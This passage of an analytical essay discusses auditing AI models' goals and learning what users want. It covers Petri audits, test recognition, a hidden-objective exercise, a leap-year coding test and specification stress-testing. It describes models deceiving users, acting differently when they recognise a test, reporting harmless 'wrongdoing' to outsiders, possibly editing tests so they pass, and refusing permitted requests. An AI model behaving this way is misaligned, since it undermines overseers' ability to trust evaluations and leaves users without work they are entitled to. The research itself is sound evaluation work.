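Two of their other tests provide better evidence. In one, they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and compared the answer with the model's ranking of the options. The largest models named their top-ranked option just over 60% of the time. The utilities therefore have some predictive value outside the question format used to estimate them, though the models still often named a lower-ranked option.

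In the other test, Mazeika and colleagues examined whether models value some outcomes as means to others. They built 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. One starting state might lead to the good end state 70% of the time and the other only 20%. In larger models, the utilities of the starting states more closely matched the values implied by their likely end states, but not when the probabilities were unrealistic. An agent with a goal would show this match, but so could a model that had learned directly from text that the better starting state is desirable, since it usually is. A more demanding test would be to describe a world in which that state leads to the bad end state and see whether the model's choice changes.

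### Answers that depend on the question

The wording of a question and the order of its options can change a model's answer, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. This keeps a model's tendency to answer "A" from raising one outcome above another, but that tendency can still distort the measured strength of a preference.

Suppose a model leans towards x with log-odds of 1 and towards whichever option comes first with log-odds of 3. It picks x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% when x comes second. The average of 55% looks like near indifference, but without the order effect the model would pick x 73% of the time. Averaging the log-odds for the two orders, 4 and −2, recovers the correct value of 1. The two orders act as two environments in which the position of x changes and the preference stays the same. To use them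 this way, the auditor needs to keep the results for each order separate.

Other inconsistencies are harder to remove. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4o's choices between outcomes involving different numbers of lives to calculate that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright. The comparisons may uncover a preference hidden by the direct answer, or the model may respond to the two kinds of question in different ways, with no single ranking behind them. To predict what the model would do as an agent, an auditor would have to give it a task where the two answers lead to different actions.

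Like many people, GPT-4o seems to discount the future hyperbolically. Its choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later fitted a hyperbolic curve well and an exponential one poorly, so an auditor shouldn't assume a constant discount factor.

### Audits that build their own scenarios

A model's answers about imagined outcomes may differ from what it does when given a task and tools. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source program for testing what a model does. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation and what to look for. A language model acting as auditor then builds the situation by playing the user and inventing the tools and their results. It adapts to what the tested model does and can roll the conversation back to try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions, such as deception of the user and self-preservation.

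In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, so each tested model produced 555 transcripts and received 2,775 scores on each dimension. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results on most dimensions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates Anthropic considered concerning. The scores are meaningful mainly relative to one another. They average over many situations not meant to provoke the behaviour being scored, so they don't estimate how often it would occur in ordinary use.

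A high score shows that a model can behave in a certain way, but several goals or habits could explain the behaviour. The trial's case study of whistleblowing shows how an auditor can narrow them down. In simulated organisations, models with powerful tools and explicit instructions to act on their own sometimes reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. Such a model might be trying to prevent harm, or reacting to a familiar story in which an employee finds incriminating documents. If the scenario involves a serious crime, a report would fit both explanations.

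Some scenarios made the supposed wrongdoing harmless, to separate ethical reasoning from a response to the structure of the narrative. For example, a company dumped clean water into the ocean or put sugar in candy. Models still sometimes tried to report it. Anthropic concludes that the models respond to a significant extent to the narrative's structure, apart from any ethical reasoning. Misunderstanding could explain some of these cases, since current models often misread what they find. A further variation could check for this by asking the model whether the water was harmful before giving it the chance to report anything.

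The auditor can also spoil a scenario by hinting at the behaviour being tested. In some early runs, it asked the tested model whether any authorities should know about a problem. A model that then reported the problem might only have been taking the hint, so researchers could no longer tell whether it was pursuing its own goal or obeying the auditor. Anthropic partly fixed this by giving the auditor clearer instructions.

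Sets of scenarios also go out of date. Anthropic points out that they can end up in the training data of new models or become too easy to serve their purpose. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a version developed with the UK AI Security Institute's Red Team, comes with more than 170. An online summary titled *Petri* describes a run on Claude Mythos Preview with 362 scenarios and judges from three companies. The first trial had found slight evidence of bias in judges, and using several companies' judges reduces the effect of any one judge's bias.

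Anthropic tested whether an audit can find a goal that nobody suspected, which adding more scenarios doesn't show by itself. It trained a model to have a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. The teams could also analyse the training data and the model's internal workings, so the exercise tested more than behavioural methods. It is valuable mainly because the right answer was known, as in the toxicity experiments.

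### When a model recognises the test

Keren and colleagues' keyhole assumption can fail for language models, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. When Anthropic published the first Petri results, it warned that such recognition made some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores harder to interpret. It expected scores that depended on extreme or implausible situations, such as those for self-preservation, to slightly underestimate the problem.

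A calculation shows how much the evidence can weaken when a model recognises a test. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model has a certain harmful goal. If the model believed her scenario was real, it would misbehave in 40% of runs with the goal and 2% without it. If it recognised the test, it would misbehave in 2% of runs whatever its goal. The auditor sees no misbehaviour in 20 runs. The table shows how strongly this result counts against the harmful goal.

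| Recognition by a model with the goal | Odds that 20 clean runs provide against the goal |
|---|---|
| Never | 18,000 to 1 |
| 90% chance, separately in each run | 2.2 to 1 |
| 90% chance, once for the whole scenario | 1.1 to 1 |
| Always | 1 to 1 |

If recognition varies from run to run, more runs will eventually answer the question. If it depends on the scenario, even a million clean runs would leave the odds at 1.1 to 1. The auditor then needs different scenarios, just as the observer of the original maze needs to move the coin. An auditor who ignores recognition would treat the evidence as 18,000 to 1 in both cases.

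Recognising that a scenario is constructed can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that takes a scenario for a game or fiction may do things it would not do to real people. So a difference between its behaviour in tests and in use doesn't by itself show that it has a hidden goal.

Anthropic tries to reduce the problem in Petri 2.0 by making the scenarios more realistic. This can make them less informative, because ordinary situations rarely show which of several possible goals an agent has. The strange situations that do are easier to recognise as tests. Reddy and colleagues faced a similar choice when they searched for unusual situations that people could still understand. An auditor can at least rank her scenarios by realism and compare the results. If misbehaviour becomes more common as the scenarios become more realistic, she should give very little weight to good behaviour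 in the less realistic ones.

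## What would have to change for language-model agents

An auditor can use a program like Petri to investigate what a trained model pursues, but someone also has to find out what people want it to pursue. That is harder when the model works as an agent, writing code or browsing the web for hours. The methods for mazes and robots rely on environments with a few adjustable parts, a set of candidate rewards, a planner that finds the best behaviour under each reward, and a person who can demonstrate the task or judge the result. For a language-model agent, a designer needs a substitute for each.

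### A test that expects the wrong answer

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to make the tests pass. She may want exactly that, or she may want a correct program and mention the tests only because she assumes they check for one. In most repositories the tests are right, so the same patch satisfies both wishes and nobody can tell from her reaction which one she has. The same ambiguity arises when a coin is always placed at the exit, because the reward doesn't show whether the goal is the coin or the exit.

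A designer can use a small repository to separate the wish for passing tests from the wish for correct code. The repository contains a function that returns the number of days in a month, and the documentation states that the function follows the Gregorian calendar. The function ignores leap years, so several tests fail. One of those tests is wrong, because it expects February 1900 to have 29 days. In the Gregorian calendar, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so that February had 28.

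If one test wrongly expects 29 days in February of a century year that isn't a leap year, an agent that pursues passing tests makes every fourth year a leap year. An agent that pursues a correct program writes the full rule, leaves that test failing and reports that the test is wrong. The designer also has to make the test file read-only. Otherwise the agent could change the expected value to 28, and then the tests would pass and the program would be correct. That result wouldn't show which goal the agent was pursuing, just as a maze run that reaches both the coin and the exit doesn't show which one the agent was after.

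Deleting the 1900 test would work less well than making it wrong, because both patches would pass without it and a programmer who cares only about the tests would have no reason to prefer either. If the better patch is worth 1, the other is worth 0 and β is 2, her choice gives an expected 0.13 bits about what she wants, compared with 0.47 bits when the wrong test is in place.

These figures assume that she sees what is at stake. She has to notice that the passing patch returns 29 for February 1900, and she has to know or look up that this is wrong. If she reads only the test report, the correct patch looks worse, because it leaves a failure. Suppose she wants a correct program and notices the problem with probability q. She then picks the correct patch with probability

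$$0.88\,q + 0.12\,(1 - q)$$

which is above one half only if q is. At q = 0.3 she picks it 35% of the time. A learner that takes her attention for granted then moves towards "tests pass" by an average of 0.61 in log-odds with every answer. Deleting the test doesn't remove the danger. She would have to notice the difference at least 57% of the time, since a programmer who overlooks it chooses at random, as one who doesn't care would.

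The designer can make the problem easier to notice by running both patches on a few thousand dates and showing her the dates where the results differ, next to the sentence about the calendar. She can then see what each patch does without being told which to prefer.

### Scenarios built from conflicting values

In Lunar Lander, Tung and colleagues could search over a single number, the strength of the wind. Language-model agents work in environments with no such short list of settings. A repository has thousands of files, along with its documentation, bug reports and messages from colleagues, and a browsing agent can also reach much of the web. However, these environments are easy to change. Villin and colleagues argue that choosing environments makes most sense when reconfiguring them takes much less effort than a demonstration, as when a laboratory changes the mass or friction of the objects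 a robot handles. Copying a repository and altering one test takes far less effort than a demonstration that occupies a programmer for an afternoon.

A language model can write the environments. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* to test model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a trade-off between the two values, as well as versions in which the user leaned strongly towards one or the other. In one example, a user due to face the board in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve the company's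 IT costs. After discarding refusals and unfinished attempts, Zhang and colleagues had more than 410,000 requests.

Twelve models from four companies then answered them. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and a model matched the actual replies to the scale. If rᵢᵛ is the score of model i for value v, the disagreement over request x is

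$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\big(r_1^v, \ldots, r_{12}^v\big)$$

where SD is the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues kept requests with a D of at least 1.5, which guarantees that two of the replies are at least 3 points apart.

To test whether disagreement points to faults in a specification, they checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three models from different companies judged each reply by majority vote. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests of each kind.

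| How Zhang and colleagues chose the requests | All five models comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When the models give very different replies and all of them fail, the specification may rule out every possible reply. In one such case, the user asked for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Providing it broke the safety rules, and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. Unanimous failures were nearly five times as common among requests selected for disagreement, but they were still only about one request in twenty, so someone has to read many scenarios to find faults in the specification.

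Disagreement between models can't reveal a fault that they all share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because, under the specification, models should present any point of view on request. A search for disagreement would have missed this scenario. The measure also doesn't subtract how much a single model's replies would vary from one attempt to the next, a weakness it shares with the entropy rules that kept sending a learner to the jail square.

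A designer could adapt the method to reward learning by replacing the twelve models with one agent that works under different guesses about what the user wants. She would keep the repositories where the resulting patches differ, and a programmer would choose between the patches. Zhang and colleagues had no step like this. They studied what models do with a specification, so they didn't measure what users want. Each scenario was also a single request, with no tools or later steps.

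The designer would need to take care with the versions in which the user favors one outcome. A programmer with ten minutes left before a release may actually prefer passing tests to a correct calendar. Evidence from several environments can be combined only if she wants the same thing in all of them, so the designer should vary the code and keep the stakes the same.

### Candidates written as sentences

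Tung et al. and Villin et al. both rely on features the learner already knows, such as metres of asphalt. Nobody has a complete list of features for a good code patch. A designer can instead write each candidate reward as a sentence, such as "the program is correct", and have a language model work out what follows from it.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) maintains a set of candidates like this while one language model questions another. In the game 20 Questions, the candidates are names of animals, celebrities or things. In a second test, they are paragraphs describing someone's taste in films, which are closer to a description of what a programmer might want from an agent.

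Simply asking a model to list the candidates works badly. When Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 guesses from a model after two answers in a celebrity guessing game, most of the guesses were the same few people, such as Vincent van Gogh. Models also suggest candidates that earlier answers rule out. GPT-4o-mini suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after the answers had established that the person was male.

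BED-LLM therefore has the model write a varied list of candidates in one go. It then checks each one against every earlier answer and discards any under which one of those answers had a probability below a threshold (0.2 in the experiments). The remaining candidates get equal weight. With GPT-4o, the method named the right animal in 93% of games, compared with 25% when the model's unchecked guesses served as the candidates.

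A strict threshold suits a game with reliable answers, but it could be disastrous with the programmer. If she wants a correct program but picks the passing patch by mistake, her answer has a probability of 0.12 under the true candidate, "the program is correct". That is below the threshold of 0.2, so one mistake would remove the true candidate from the list, and the check would reject it again whenever the model proposed it. A Bayesian learner would only lower its probability. For human answers, a designer should either weight the candidates by Bayes' rule or set the threshold well below the rate of honest mistakes.

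A reward described in words also depends on how the reader interprets them. The three judges in Zhang and colleagues' study read the same specification and the same replies, but each pair agreed on only 68 to 77% of verdicts. One reply gave a parent a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 passed the reply because it contained no false statement. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established theories made it less accurate. If a learner concludes that the programmer wants "a correct program" and passes that phrase to an agent, the agent may interpret it differently from the model that tested the candidates.

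The list of candidate rewards may also omit the right one. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year to stay compatible with an older spreadsheet program. A programmer whose software exchanges dates with Excel might therefore want February 1900 to have 29 days, even though she knows it had 28. With only two candidates on the list, her choice would look like indifference to correctness. Excel correctly omits the leap day in 2100, so her response to a wrong test for that year in a second repository can distinguish her from a programmer who is indifferent to correctness.

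| What the programmer wants | Test expects 29 days in February 1900 | Test expects 29 days in February 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | 29 | 29 |
| The correct calendar | 28 | 28 |
| Dates that match Excel | 29 | 28 |

The second repository is easy to build once someone has thought of Excel. No selection rule would lead a learner that considers only the other two wishes to prefer it, because both repositories separate those two equally well. Letting the programmer explain her choice in a sentence might be the easiest way to find the third wish.

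### Prompting in place of training

Before showing anyone two patches, the designer has to know what an agent would produce under each candidate reward. For simulated robots, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a new policy for every estimate of the reward. The scaling of their ED-AIRL method implies about 500 training runs for 20 environments and 5 rounds, though counting the runs in the algorithm individually gives 280. If each run took a coding agent a day of reinforcement learning, choosing five repositories would take at least nine months on one set of machines.

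The obvious substitute for training is to tell an existing agent which wish to pursue. Trying 5 candidate wishes in 20 repositories, three times each, takes 300 attempts. Each attempt might take a few minutes in a small repository, and the attempts can run in parallel. The designer can also reuse the attempts in later rounds as long as the candidates stay the same.

BED-LLM relies on a one-step version of this. It gives a model a candidate, such as a particular animal or a description of someone's taste, and reads the probability of each answer to a question. A small number of candidates may be enough to choose a question. In one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined, five questions ranked in the same order of usefulness with 10 candidates as with 85.

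Predicting one answer is much easier than predicting hours of work. If an agent follows its assigned wish at each step with probability 0.98, independently of the other steps, it follows the wish through all 50 steps of a task only 36% of the time. A difference between two runs may therefore come from drift rather than from the candidates.

An agent prompted to pursue a wish may also fail to pursue it in the best way. An agent told to care only about the tests may still write the full leap-year rule, because that is how programmers usually write it. Both patches would then leave the 1900 test failing, and the designer might discard a repository that does separate the wishes. A repository can also look uninformative because the agent refuses under every candidate. Zhang and colleagues found that some larger models refused to write a snippet with "unsafe" types, a normal feature of the programming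 language Rust, while smaller models did not. In a small repository, the designer can avoid both problems by writing the missing patch herself.

### Questions that take minutes

A programmer who delegates a day's work doesn't want to do it herself as a demonstration. She could instead read two finished versions and choose the better one, but that may take her an hour, and her choice would give at most 1 bit of information. If a question about one disputed date takes two minutes, she could answer 30 such questions in the same hour.

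*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared short questions with other ways of learning people's preferences in a study of 388 people. GPT-4 had to predict each participant's answers to new cases about which articles they would want to read, when they thought it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a piece of software should accept. In some groups, it first questioned each participant for up to five minutes, either by inventing cases for them to label or by asking yes-or-no or open-ended questions. Other participants wrote a short description of what they wanted or, in the article task only, labelled existing articles.

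The questions led to better final predictions than the written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and did better in 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewards learning quickly. Li and colleagues found statistically significant advantages only for the articles and the email addresses. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less.

The email task is the closest to a coding agent's work, since its result is a rule that software has to follow. In this task, the written descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information. That may be noise, but some people also described rules they didn't apply. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Only the invented cases gave a significant improvement over no information. This fits the idea behind the leap-year repository,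 that people may recognise what they want in a concrete case after failing to put it into words.

GPT-4 chose its questions without calculating how informative they would be. BED-LLM adds that calculation. It has a model propose several questions, uses the current candidates to estimate each question's expected information gain, and asks the question with the highest estimate. The table shows how often GPT-4o had the right answer by the end of 20 Questions.

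| How the method chooses questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model asks what it likes | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model sees the candidates and picks a question | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Most unpredictable answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Highest information gain (BED-LLM) | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The last two rows differ for the same reason as on the grid with the jail. Someone's favourite ice cream is hard to predict but reveals nothing about their taste in films. In a test with 200 simulated viewers and five questions each, choosing the questions whose answers were hardest to predict did no better than letting the model choose its questions freely, while BED-LLM produced film recommendations that suited the viewers better.

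Choudhury and colleagues calculated information gain in BED-LLM, but all the answers came from language models, and a language model also rated the films. Li and colleagues had real people answer but didn't calculate information gain. Results from simulated answers may not hold for people. In Zhou and Biyik's simulated control tasks, the chosen questions stopped beating random ones once crowdworkers answered them. These studies don't show whether calculated information gain helps when a real programmer answers.

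Even well-chosen short questions can also miss problems that only appear over a long task. A programmer might approve each of an agent's forty small changes but reject the result because together they leave a program nobody can maintain. Li and colleagues, Choudhury and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all tested short exchanges, not agents that worked for hours. Their results therefore can't show whether learning from such questions makes an agent's work on a long task closer to what the person wanted.

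Researchers could compare ways for an agent to learn what a programmer wants by recruiting programmers with projects of their own. The agent would get the same amount of each programmer's time. Some programmers would choose between patches in repositories that a selection rule had picked, some would do so in random repositories, and some would write instructions. The agent would then work on each project for several hours, and the programmer would review the outcome without knowing which method had produced it. She would need enough time to find problems such as the wrong date. Otherwise, agents would score well by making the test report look good.

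### How much language models could take over

At best, language models would make every part of this work take less effort, because they start out knowing a lot about what people tend to want, which a maze learner does not. In the email task, GPT-4 did about as well with no information about the participant as with a written description. But participants differed enough that general knowledge could not replace asking. Across Li and colleagues' test cases, the average entropy of participants' yes-or-no answers was 0.77 bits, out of a possible 1.

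Models can also generate more environments than any designer could by hand, as Zhang and colleagues' 410,000 requests show. They can simulate users too. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as invented people with given interests and opinions, and found that it simulated participants well for articles and email addresses. A designer could try out repositories on simulated programmers first and use real programmers' time only for the most promising ones.

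The same simulation failed for the questions about stealing bread. Even a simulated user that works on average can mislead a designer about a particular environment. Suppose simulated programmers notice the wrong date 90% of the time. A learner that allows for this rate would expect to gain 0.38 bits per answer from the leap-year repository. If real programmers notice it only 30% of the time, they supply 0.05 bits per answer, and another repository might have been a much better choice.

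Errors that the models share are harder to detect. If one model writes the repository, produces the patches and plays the programmer, a mistaken belief about leap years could pass through all three stages without causing disagreement. Using different models helps somewhat. BED-LLM kept its advantage when a different model gave the answers, and in the film test the benefit was clearest when the two models came from different families. But models trained on much the same text may still share a mistake that only a person or an outside check, such as a reliable calendar, would expose.

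Generated sets also have gaps that come from the generator. Zhang and colleagues report that their scenarios contain few genuine biological or chemical dangers because safety measures blocked many requests to write them. A designer who uses the same models to build repositories may get few that involve malicious code, even though a misunderstanding there could do the most harm.

Adding more scenarios doesn't guarantee anything about situations outside the set. Even Kleine Buening and colleagues' zero-regret guarantee requires a fixed list of environments and a list of candidate rewards that includes the intended one, and with language-model agents neither list is ever complete. A designer can still make a statistical claim. If an agent does what people want in all 300 tasks drawn at random from its real work, she can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 1% of such tasks. She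 can't make that claim from 300 tasks that a model invented, because nobody knows how often such situations occur or which ones the model left out.
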